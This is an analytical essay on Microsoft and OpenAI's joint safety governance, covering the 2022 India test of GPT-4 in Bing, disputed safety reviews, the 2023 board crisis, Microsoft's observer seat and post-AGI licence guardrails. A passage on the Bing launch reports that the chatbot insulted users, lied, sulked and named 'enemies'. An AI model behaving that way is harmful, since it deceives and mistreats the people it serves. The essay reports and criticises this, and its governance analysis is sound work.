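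In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be how the tests began, but the statement doesn't identify the model Indian users were talking to in November 2022. Microsoft has also said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with it in the summer of 2022, so GPT-4 was available in time for the November test.

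The New Yorker's investigation found that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 itself through Bing in India in 2022, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. The model matters because the joint review was for new frontier models. If Microsoft had been testing only an old model, it could plausibly have argued that the board had nothing to review.

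In a passage that Zvi quotes, The New Yorker also described how OpenAI's directors found out. As Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released the system there before completing the safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored".

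This passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT, while Madhyamam refers to GPT-4 in Bing. Both almost certainly describe the same test. ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, so the passage probably uses the name loosely for a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology.

Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, that is considerably worse than missing a procedural step. But this detail is secondhand, and it closely resembles a better-known report that OpenAI urged Microsoft to delay the Bing launch, which came three months after the test, so the two episodes may have been confused.

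Microsoft could argue that a limited test is not a release. Software companies constantly try new features on a small share of their users, and a board that had to review every trial would soon be overwhelmed. That argument is weaker when the trial is the first time the public uses a new frontier model. According to Madhyamam, the users did not know they were using GPT-4. The term "downstream deployment" also seems broad enough to cover a public test, although Microsoft was describing the process as of October 2023, and the rules in November 2022 may have been narrower.

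The known harm from the test was small, mainly rude and unsettling messages. Bypassing the board is more worrying as a precedent. Its review was supposed to establish what GPT-4 could do before the public used it, and without that work Microsoft could not have known that the worst result would be insults. OpenAI and Microsoft may have done some of the work elsewhere, but that would not excuse bypassing the body they had created to do it.

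Zvi thinks the test also had permanent effects, because it introduced the idea of Sydney into the training data of later models. The February launch is a more likely cause, because it produced far more published conversations and news coverage than the test, which produced a handful of posts on a support forum.

### Altman's assurances about GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the body had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders.

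Altman might have misunderstood the status of the other two features, or expected them to be approved within days. A busy chief executive can easily be wrong about one item, but being wrong about two of three is harder to excuse, particularly when he knew the directors might find these features controversial.

The directors relied on the joint board's decisions as evidence that OpenAI was releasing its models carefully, but they heard about those decisions from Altman, who was responsible for the releases under review. If the joint board had sent its written decisions to the directors, Toner would not have had to find out for herself, and the directors would have noticed that no decision covered the test in India.

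Communication with the nonprofit's board was also poor on matters other than safety reviews. In a video deposition, Toner said, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things". The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that she was describing how the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

### The Bing launch and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, as a preview for a limited number of users. It did so despite a warning from OpenAI to move slowly, according to TechYes, which reproduces an article from The Verge about a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's team worried about releasing a chatbot too early when it was based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and warned that reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time.

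Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the strangest behavior came in long ones, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. TechYes's copy of the June 2023 article describes months of work before users could have long exchanges again.

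When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version for five weeks, in an announcement quoted by Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Microsoft, the licensee, had therefore decided when the public first got access to OpenAI's most advanced model, a decision the developer normally makes.

Microsoft described the launch to the British government as an example of careful practice. It wrote that its own testers and OpenAI's had probed the model extensively, and that the chatbot itself then went through several rounds of testing before the preview. Some testers acted as attackers and others as ordinary users. Microsoft also listed its safeguards, including content filters, links to sources, a gradual release and the limit on conversation length.

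The gradual release deserves some credit because it let Microsoft discover the problem while relatively few people had access. Limiting conversations to five turns was a quick and effective response. But Microsoft listed this alongside the other safeguards without mentioning that the limit came after the chatbot misbehaved, so readers could easily assume it was in place at launch.

The complaint from India also makes it harder to present the February behavior as a surprise. A post on a support forum shows that a warning was available to Microsoft, but not that the executives who approved the launch had read it. The Decoder's conclusion that Microsoft had known about the chatbot's flaws and released it anyway therefore goes a little beyond the evidence. If the executives hadn't read the warning, the test had failed at its main purpose, to learn how the chatbot behaved with real users.

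It's uncertain whether the joint board approved the launch. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4 but gave no date, and the review may have concerned the version OpenAI released in March. Some outside observers suspected that Microsoft had received GPT-4 before OpenAI completed its safety training and had then trained it separately for Bing. Microsoft's phrase "customized for search" is compatible with that but doesn't prove it. If they were right, approval of OpenAI's finished model would have been of little use to people using Bing, because Bing ran a different version.

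OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for its warning. It had released ChatGPT only ten weeks earlier, and a rival chatbot with a better model threatened to take some of its users. Its forecast was still correct, and Microsoft could have judged the technical advice on its merits. The reported warning concerned inaccurate and erratic answers, not catastrophic risk, so Microsoft's response is a weak guide to how it would have treated evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

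### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. In this case OpenAI, not Microsoft, was accused of trying to avoid the joint board.

The best evidence comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. The court played her video deposition on May 6, 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

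Sutskever had made the same allegation in a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors in 2023. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who may have been general counsel, and to the Deployment Safety Board. But Sutskever's evidence adds little to Murati's. In his deposition on October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he testified that the screenshots in that section came from her and that he had not spoken to Kwon.

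OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, focused on this weakness, asking Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. He said he didn't know. She then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He testified that he had not learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

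At trial, Musk's lawyer Molo made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. When Molo put this to Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer is sensible, but it assumed Molo's account was true, and Schizer had no role in establishing that.

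Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misrepresented the lawyers' view to her. She was a direct participant, testified under oath, and had a job that gave her reason to care about the answer. However, she had left OpenAI to start a competing company, which is a reason for some caution. It remains unproven that GPT-4 Turbo reached the public without a review, since Murati might have discovered the discrepancy and sent the model to the board anyway.

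OpenAI could also have had a reasonable argument for skipping a review. If the board had approved GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo was no more capable, it might not have crossed a new threshold. But a lower price can make a model more dangerous even if its abilities have barely changed, because someone running a fraud could afford to send many more messages. The ability to read longer documents might also create new risks. Rules based on capability thresholds have to specify how to treat modified versions, or a developer can keep making changes that seem too small to need a review.

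At trial, Microsoft generally distanced itself from events inside OpenAI. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, observed that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" That was a fair point about a private conversation between Altman and Murati, but it is less persuasive for the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft helped to run. If OpenAI had released Turbo without a required review, Microsoft's members of the board should have noticed that no documents had arrived. Nothing in the reported testimony indicates that they objected.

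### The licensee's freedom to deploy

The India test and the Bing launch show how little OpenAI could do once Microsoft had a model. OpenAI had told Kahn in 2019 that it could decline to license a technology if that conflicted with its mission, but this option was useful only before OpenAI handed over the model. By November 2022 Microsoft had GPT-4, the computers to run it and a search engine with a large audience, so it needed nothing more from OpenAI.

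OpenAI could still have tried to persuade Microsoft to wait, accused it of breaking an agreement, or withheld its next model. All of these would have been awkward in late 2022, when OpenAI was waiting for Microsoft's next $10 billion. A public argument over a chatbot test could have endangered that investment, which Microsoft announced two weeks before the Bing launch. This may help explain why, in Hilton's words, OpenAI ignored the breach, though no document shows that anyone reasoned this way.

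A license can give the licensor more control than this. Companies that license their brands, for example, often reserve the right to inspect a product before it goes on sale. OpenAI could have asked for a term that barred Microsoft from offering a new model to the public until both companies had approved it in writing, and that let OpenAI suspend access if Microsoft went ahead without approval. Microsoft would have had good commercial reasons to resist, because OpenAI could have used such a term to hold back a competing product. The companies could have reduced that risk by limiting refusals to listed safety grounds and letting an outside expert settle disagreements quickly.

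Without a way to enforce its reviews, the board could be thorough and still offer limited protection. Suppose it would catch 80% of the dangerous releases it reviews, but one release in four never reaches it. It would then catch 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of dangerous releases. The share would probably be even lower, because companies are most tempted to skip a review when they expect it to cause a delay, and those are often the releases that most need one.

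Nobody outside the companies knows how often they skipped a review. The known cases come from journalists and Musk's lawyers, who were looking for failures. A review that went smoothly would have attracted no attention. Microsoft's statement that several models went through the process is credible, and those reviews may have led to improvements the companies never publicized. Still, a single skipped review matters a great deal if it involves the first public use of a much more powerful model.

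Both companies also profited when people used OpenAI's models, so neither had much financial incentive to object if the other rushed. An outside regulator would not have had this conflict of interest, and Microsoft told the British government that it supported licensing for the development and deployment of highly capable models. Under licensing, a company that skipped a review would have risked losing its permission to operate, a far greater deterrent than a complaint from its business partner.

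### The board after 2023

The board's methods seem to have improved during its first years. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This is modest praise, but hardly anyone had experience reviewing such models in 2021. Lopatto's report describes the board as OpenAI's, but Toner probably meant the joint board.

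In December 2023 OpenAI announced its own review process. ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, reported that a new Safety Advisory Group would examine safety reports and send them to the company's leadership and its board of directors at the same time. Leadership would make the decision, and the directors could reverse it. Sending the reports to both addressed the problem Toner had encountered a year earlier, when the directors had depended on Altman's summary. ETV Bharat mentioned no role for Microsoft.

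The new group may not have replaced the joint board. OpenAI could have used its own process to decide whether a model was ready and then sent the evidence to the joint board, much as Microsoft ran a separate product review afterward. OpenAI later added a Safety and Security Committee, and Microsoft wrote its own framework for frontier models, so each company became better able to review models without the other.

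It is unclear whether the joint board still operates or whether the companies formally ended it. If it still operates, the April 2026 amendment has made its job harder, because OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. A Microsoft–OpenAI board could review a model before its first release but would have no obvious authority over how Amazon or Google deployed the model.

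## The 2023 board crisis and Microsoft's observer seat

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman as chief executive. Microsoft helped run the Deployment Safety Board, but it had no seat on OpenAI's board and learned of the firing shortly before the public did. Over the next four days, Microsoft helped reverse the decision. One of its executives then attended OpenAI's board meetings as an observer for about seven months.

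### The seat Microsoft never filled

The Competition and Markets Authority found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. The authority's published decision doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to OpenAI's mission, so a Microsoft employee on the board would have had a conflict of interest whenever the mission and Microsoft's profits diverged. Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft didn't want a seat, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

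Microsoft had an informal link to OpenAI's board for most of this time. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards from March 2017 to March 2023, according to Musk's complaint, as summarized in the US Department of Justice and FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Hoffman was not Microsoft's appointee, and he left OpenAI's board eight months before the crisis.

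A Microsoft director probably couldn't have saved Altman by voting. Four of the board's six members voted to remove him: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. With a Microsoft director as a seventh member, four would still have been a majority. But the four would have found it harder to plan his removal in secret, and Microsoft might have heard their complaints about Altman before they acted.

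### The firing and the hiring offer

The night before they dismissed Altman, the directors told Murati, their choice for interim chief executive. GeekWire reported that she called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on Friday. In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no details. In a more specific memo to the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

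By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence". Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The money would have matched the employees' pay and the value of the shares they stood to lose.

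Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman to lead a new research lab. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only director to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat.

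#### How the offer changed the board's calculation

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner said the offer had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign more believable. It removed most of the financial loss they would have faced from giving up valuable shares, and it let them stay together rather than scatter among several companies.

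The offer also meant that if the board held firm, the directors would keep legal control of a company with few people left to run it. Most of the researchers would continue their work at Microsoft, which answered to its shareholders and already had a license to the models they had built. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to bring Altman back and keep his team under a nonprofit board. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing and then for the reversal, gave a similar reason. He described his change of mind as "a Hail Mary" and testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

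Nadella gave two explanations for offering every OpenAI employee a job at Microsoft. In his deposition, he said the worst outcome would have been for them to leave for Microsoft's competitors. This is convincing, since Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. At trial, he added that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". That is harder to accept, because the offer gave employees less reason to respect the board's decision, whatever Nadella intended.

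The directors faced other pressure besides Microsoft's offer. By Scott's account, soon after the firing and before Microsoft had offered anything, a "whole horde" of employees told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Rival AI companies would gladly have hired many of them. Without the offer, the board might well still have lost, though more slowly and with more of the staff staying.

Microsoft needed money, computers and a license to OpenAI's technology to do this. It didn't need any other contractual right, including its reported right to end the 2019 deal if OpenAI replaced its chief executive. A clause barring Microsoft from recruiting OpenAI's staff might have protected the board's power to fire Altman, but accounts of the crisis don't mention one. Such clauses are common in business partnerships, although California courts are often reluctant to enforce them.

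### Who chose the new directors

On November 21, while negotiating his return, Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. The court first released the messages with most of the names blacked out, and the full version came out during Nadella's testimony in May 2026.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her too, and to Bing Gordon, a games executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. His suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined OpenAI's board.

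Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one to "personally vet and approve" the nonprofit's new directors. Toberoff said that a giant for-profit corporation had essentially chosen the people who were supposed to govern OpenAI in the public interest. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

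The messages don't completely fit either account. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, yet Summers joined the board. Greene and Gordon did not join, but neither did most of the people Microsoft's executives praised. The British regulator found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the old directors, and that Altman consulted Microsoft on their replacements but Microsoft's role was not decisive. So Nadella vetted candidates, but saying he approved them overstates his role.

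Nadella's version understates his influence, though. Altman's bargaining position depended partly on Microsoft's job offer, and he asked its executives about the final list, "can you guys live with it?" He had good reason not to propose anyone Nadella had rejected, and the old directors could not override Nadella's objection to a candidate whose name never reached them.

The jury never reached the claim against Microsoft, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported, so the verdict didn't settle the matter.

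#### "I didn't think the challenge was safety"

The people Nadella suggested for OpenAI's board were mostly general business leaders. Musk's lawyer asked him why none of them had a background in safety. Nadella answered, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." He said the challenge was to find a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

This is defensible as a view of the situation that Tuesday. OpenAI was close to losing most of its staff, and directors who had run large organizations could help prevent that. A collapse might also have been bad for safety.

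But Nadella had little basis for ruling out safety as a reason for Altman's firing. He testified that the old board never gave him a specific explanation and that he suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He judged the directors' decision without knowing what was in a long memo they had received, which accused Altman of dishonesty, including about safety reviews. The directors were partly responsible for this, because they had told Microsoft, their largest partner, almost nothing, even after it started working against them.

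The choice of directors also mattered long after the emergency. The outside directors who left, Toner and McCauley, had experience in AI safety and governance, while the three members of the new board came from business and economic policy. In Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Taylor promised to add people with expertise ranging "from technology to safety to policy". The board seems to have had no AI safety researcher for about nine months, until Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of AI systems, joined in August 2024. The new directors could have appointed one at any time, so they bear most of the responsibility for the delay.

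### What an observer could learn and do

On November 29, 2023, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed a report that the enlarged board would have no seat for Microsoft or other investors. Altman and Taylor announced the same day that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. The two accounts are compatible because an observer is not a director. According to The Star's *Microsoft executive Dee Templeton joins OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft's representative could attend board meetings and see confidential information, but could not vote on matters such as the choice of directors.

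Unlike a director, an observer also generally has no duty to put the organization's interests first. That made the role easier to combine with a job at Microsoft, but it meant that Microsoft's observer could listen to a discussion of OpenAI's mission and consider only Microsoft's interests.

*OpenAI's reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) says the seat was meant to prevent more nasty surprises for Microsoft. The choice of observer fits this. The observer, Dee Templeton, was a Microsoft vice president who reported to Scott and led the team that managed the company's technical partnerships, including the one with OpenAI. She was well placed to notice a threat to the partnership. If Microsoft had wanted the seat mainly for safety, someone from its responsible AI staff would have been a more natural choice.

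#### Did Microsoft take up the role?

Some reports in July 2024 suggested that Microsoft had never held the observer seat. ABS-CBN's *Microsoft drops OpenAI board seat as scrutiny increases* (2024), a story by the news agency AFP, opened by saying that Microsoft had "ditched plans" to take a non-voting position. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, wrote that both companies had dropped plans to take board roles. Both articles said further down that Microsoft had held the role. The confusion probably came from covering the two companies in one sentence, since Apple was due to get a seat and never took it.

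Microsoft took up the observer seat. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (January 2024) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Templeton had already begun attending meetings. OpenAI later confirmed in court that she had held an observer seat, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. OpenAI had no obvious reason to concede this if it was untrue, because Musk was using the seat against the company.

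The start date is less certain. Musk's complaint puts it in November 2023, the month of the announcement, while the British regulator says Microsoft acquired the right in December. It is also unclear how many meetings Templeton attended.

#### The value of the seat for safety

Several safety matters came before OpenAI's leaders while Templeton was an observer. The new Safety Advisory Group was due to send its reports to the board, so she may have seen the same information about new models as the directors. The law firm WilmerHale was reviewing Altman's firing for the board. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and OpenAI soon disbanded its Superalignment Team, which had researched how to keep far more powerful AI under control. If the directors discussed that decision, an observer could have heard whether any of them objected.

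None of this is certain, because companies commonly ask observers to leave when directors take legal advice or discuss a conflict of interest. The directors would have had grounds to exclude Templeton whenever they talked about Microsoft. Board papers are also only as reliable as the information management supplies, as the previous directors had found with the India test.

As Microsoft's observer, Templeton could not vote to delay an OpenAI release. If she had heard something alarming, she could still have asked questions in the meeting and, if confidentiality rules allowed, warned her superiors. Microsoft could then have raised the matter with Altman, checked the model itself or delayed its own products. There is no public evidence that Microsoft used anything she learned to press for more caution.

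### The withdrawal letter

Microsoft gave up the seat "effective immediately" in a letter dated July 9, 2024. Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat* attributes the letter to Keith Dolliver, Microsoft's deputy general counsel. In the letter, which Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* quotes at length, Microsoft said it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board. It had since seen "significant progress" from the new directors, was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer considered its limited role necessary.

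That reason is plausible, because OpenAI had appointed more directors and the danger of another sudden firing had probably fallen. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft would give up a seat that had almost no drawbacks and had protected it from surprises. Reporters looked to competition law for a better explanation. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States were all examining the partnership. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer quoted in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* (Chan, 2024), thought it was hard not to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision.

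The dates support Haffner. The British decision cites a submission dated July 8, the day before the letter, in which Microsoft argued that recent events showed OpenAI's independence. That argument was harder to win while a Microsoft executive attended OpenAI's board meetings. The letter described the position as having given Microsoft insight into the board's activities "without compromising its independence", wording that suggests Dolliver expected regulators to read it.

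OpenAI may have had its own reasons. The week before, Bloomberg had reported that Phil Schiller of Apple would get an observer seat, which would have let executives from two rival technology companies hear OpenAI's plans. After Microsoft left, OpenAI decided to have no observers.

#### Could an observer break competition law?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, forbids a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. It aims to prevent competitors from coordinating or exchanging sensitive information. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that harm resulted.

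In January 2025 the two US antitrust agencies argued in a filing in Musk's case that the ban applies whatever form the relationship takes. They cited an earlier ruling that a company can't avoid it by giving its representative on a competitor's board a title other than director or officer. In December 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent had given up its right to appoint directors or observers at Epic Games, a video game maker, after scrutiny from the Justice Department. The agencies took no position on the facts of Musk's case, so they didn't find that Templeton's role had broken the law. But their filing shows that Microsoft had a legal risk to avoid in July 2024.

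The agencies also argued that leaving a board doesn't necessarily end the problem, because companies keep the sensitive information they have exchanged. This may be an advantage for safety. If Templeton had learned of a flaw in a model, Microsoft would still have known about it in August. But a board paper that describes a flaw will often describe the unreleased product too. A joint body that receives only safety evidence, as the Deployment Safety Board was meant to, creates less risk of collusion than a seat at board meetings.

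### What access Microsoft lost and kept

Microsoft lost the right to see the papers that OpenAI's directors received and to hear them discuss those papers. It kept several other sources of information:

- The contracts required OpenAI to disclose certain things to Microsoft. The published British decision leaves out what they were.
- Senior decision-makers at the two companies had arrangements for regular contact.
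- Microsoft had a right to place staff inside OpenAI.
- The Deployment Safety Board gave Microsoft evidence about new frontier models, if it was still operating.
- OpenAI promised regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

For technical questions, working directly with OpenAI's models may have been more useful to Microsoft than the observer seat, because an engineer who works with a model learns more about its weaknesses than someone who reads a summary for directors. The meetings OpenAI promised its investors were probably the weakest replacement for the seat, since OpenAI could decide what to present and Microsoft would hear it alongside other investors.

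The observer seat was most useful for learning what the directors thought of OpenAI's managers, because the other channels mostly depended on those managers or their staff. Without the seat, if the directors came to doubt the chief executive's account of a safety review again, as they had in 2023, Microsoft could have heard about it only minutes before they acted.

### The British finding of influence without control

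The Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation on December 8, 2023, largely because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. Under British law, a company has material influence over another if it can sway the other's policy, meaning its strategic direction and market behavior. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, even without a legal majority. The regulator can review a move from influence to control as if it were a merger. It thought Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, and Microsoft admitted this, at little legal risk because the time limit for reviewing that step had passed. The remaining issue was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

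In its decision of March 5, 2025, the regulator concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The board had fired Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put heavy pressure on the directors.

The regulator found the same pattern in commercial matters. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. But OpenAI also found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. The regulator concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy. It counted the loss of the observer seat among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits, so giving up the seat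 helped Microsoft's case, though probably only a little.

This is the most authoritative finding on the relationship, but it describes the relationship as it stood in early 2025. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers. It might have found the case harder in December 2023, when OpenAI had fewer alternatives and a board of three. The regulator concluded that it lacked jurisdiction, which does not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

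The legal test is whether one company has a continuing ability to direct another's business. Microsoft didn't have that ability over OpenAI in November 2023, but a job offer lasting a few days was enough to help defeat the board's decision to replace OpenAI's chief executive. A later board with serious safety concerns would have to expect the same response from Microsoft, or from any other company rich enough to hire OpenAI's staff.

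## Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models and to build AGI itself

When Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023, its license did not cover AGI. According to later reports, its contract also kept it from building AGI on its own. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to models that OpenAI makes after AGI and allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

### What Microsoft may use, and until when

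Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI is reached before then. Its rights to research IP end in 2030 or when the expert panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

In its announcement, OpenAI drew the line around research IP as follows:

- Research IP includes development methods, and also models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.
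- It excludes a model's weights and its architecture, meaning the design of the neural network.
- It excludes inference code, which runs a finished model, and fine-tuning code, which adapts one through further training.
- It excludes intellectual property for data centers, both hardware and software.

Microsoft keeps its rights to everything excluded from the definition of research IP. OpenAI gave no separate end date for those rights, but 2032 presumably applies, because weights and code are most of what a model license covers. It's unclear whether Microsoft would have to stop running OpenAI's models after 2032 or would only stop receiving new ones. The agreement removed OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's license.

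OpenAI didn't mention training data or the code for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other material. That code contains many of a developer's most valuable methods, so it is probably research IP. If so, Microsoft could still run and adapt an OpenAI model after its research rights ended, but would struggle to build a successor.

This division would protect much less once the model was an AGI. An AGI would presumably be good at AI research, so Microsoft could ask it to work out how OpenAI had built it. Microsoft could also train a new model on the AGI's answers (distillation). Unless the contract forbids both, Microsoft could use the weights to recover much of what it lost with the research rights.

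The treatment of internal models matters most for safety. Developers normally use a new model themselves before they release it, so the same weights could start as research IP and become ordinary licensed technology on release. OpenAI could also decide never to release a model, and Microsoft would have had no right to that model once the panel had verified AGI. The October 2025 agreement therefore kept part of the original carve-out's value, because OpenAI could still withhold an AGI that it thought too dangerous to sell.

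But until the expert panel reached a verdict, Microsoft's research rights would also have covered OpenAI's internal AGI. A board trying to restrict access to a dangerous system might have spent months arguing with Microsoft about it.

### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This is the only safety condition in the announcement, and OpenAI didn't define it there.

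"Guardrails" could mean filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests, security measures against theft of the weights, or limits on what the model may do without a person's approval. It is also unclear whether guardrails are a condition of the license. If they are, Microsoft has no right to use an AGI without them, and OpenAI could ask a court to stop Microsoft from doing so. OpenAI would have a much weaker case if the term only describes how the companies expect Microsoft to behave.

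The term's value depends heavily on who sets the guardrails. If OpenAI can set them alone, it almost has a veto, since it could demand safeguards that take a year to build. Microsoft is unlikely to have accepted that after worrying for so long about losing access. If Microsoft sets them, the term adds little to its own existing policies. It seems more likely that the contract sets an agreed standard or leaves the decision to a joint body like the Deployment Safety Board, because each company had reason to distrust the other's judgment. The expert panel probably doesn't set them, since its only announced job was to verify AGI.

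Enforcement would be hardest after a release. OpenAI might start selling an AGI, later discover that it can help people design viruses, and withdraw it from its own products. Microsoft would still have a copy and might believe that its filters were good enough. If the contract let OpenAI suspend the license, OpenAI could demand that Microsoft stop the same day. Otherwise, it would have to persuade a judge that Microsoft's filters were not "appropriate", despite testimony from Microsoft's experts. Outsiders generally can't sue to enforce a contract between two companies, so the public would depend on OpenAI being willing to sue.

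The condition also covers only models made after AGI. The ordinary license would still let Microsoft use an earlier model with dangerous biological knowledge, subject to any other rules that applied.

OpenAI's announcement of the April 2026 amendment mentioned neither guardrails nor AGI. If the contract no longer defines when AGI has arrived, no model is "post-AGI", and the guardrails condition may never apply. The companies might instead have extended the condition to every model, dropped it, or kept a definition of AGI for this purpose alone. The difference could matter soon. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division that builds the company's own models, expects AI to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. Microsoft's license would then have at least four years left.

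### An AGI in January 2027

Suppose OpenAI finishes an AGI in January 2027 and declares it at once. Where the contract gives the expert panel a role, the panel verifies the declaration in April. Microsoft's rights would differ under each version of the terms:

| Technology | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models OpenAI delivered before AGI | Probably yes | Yes, through 2032 | Yes, through 2032 |
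| Weights of an AGI that OpenAI sells | No | Yes, with guardrails | Yes, but guardrails unknown |
| The AGI's architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | No | Yes | Probably yes |
| Confidential methods behind the AGI | No | Until April 2027 | Unknown |
| Weights of an AGI kept for internal use | No | Until April 2027 | Unknown |

The first column applies only if the declaration was valid. Under the profit test reported for 2023, it might have been invalid, in which case Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's new technology.

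Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's access would have been widest between January and April, when it would have had rights to the AGI's weights and the methods behind them, even if OpenAI had not yet released the system. Microsoft's engineers could have learned a great deal in those three months, and OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to that knowledge once the panel had ruled. Microsoft might have had to stop using methods it had already built into its own models, or it might only have lost the right to new ones.

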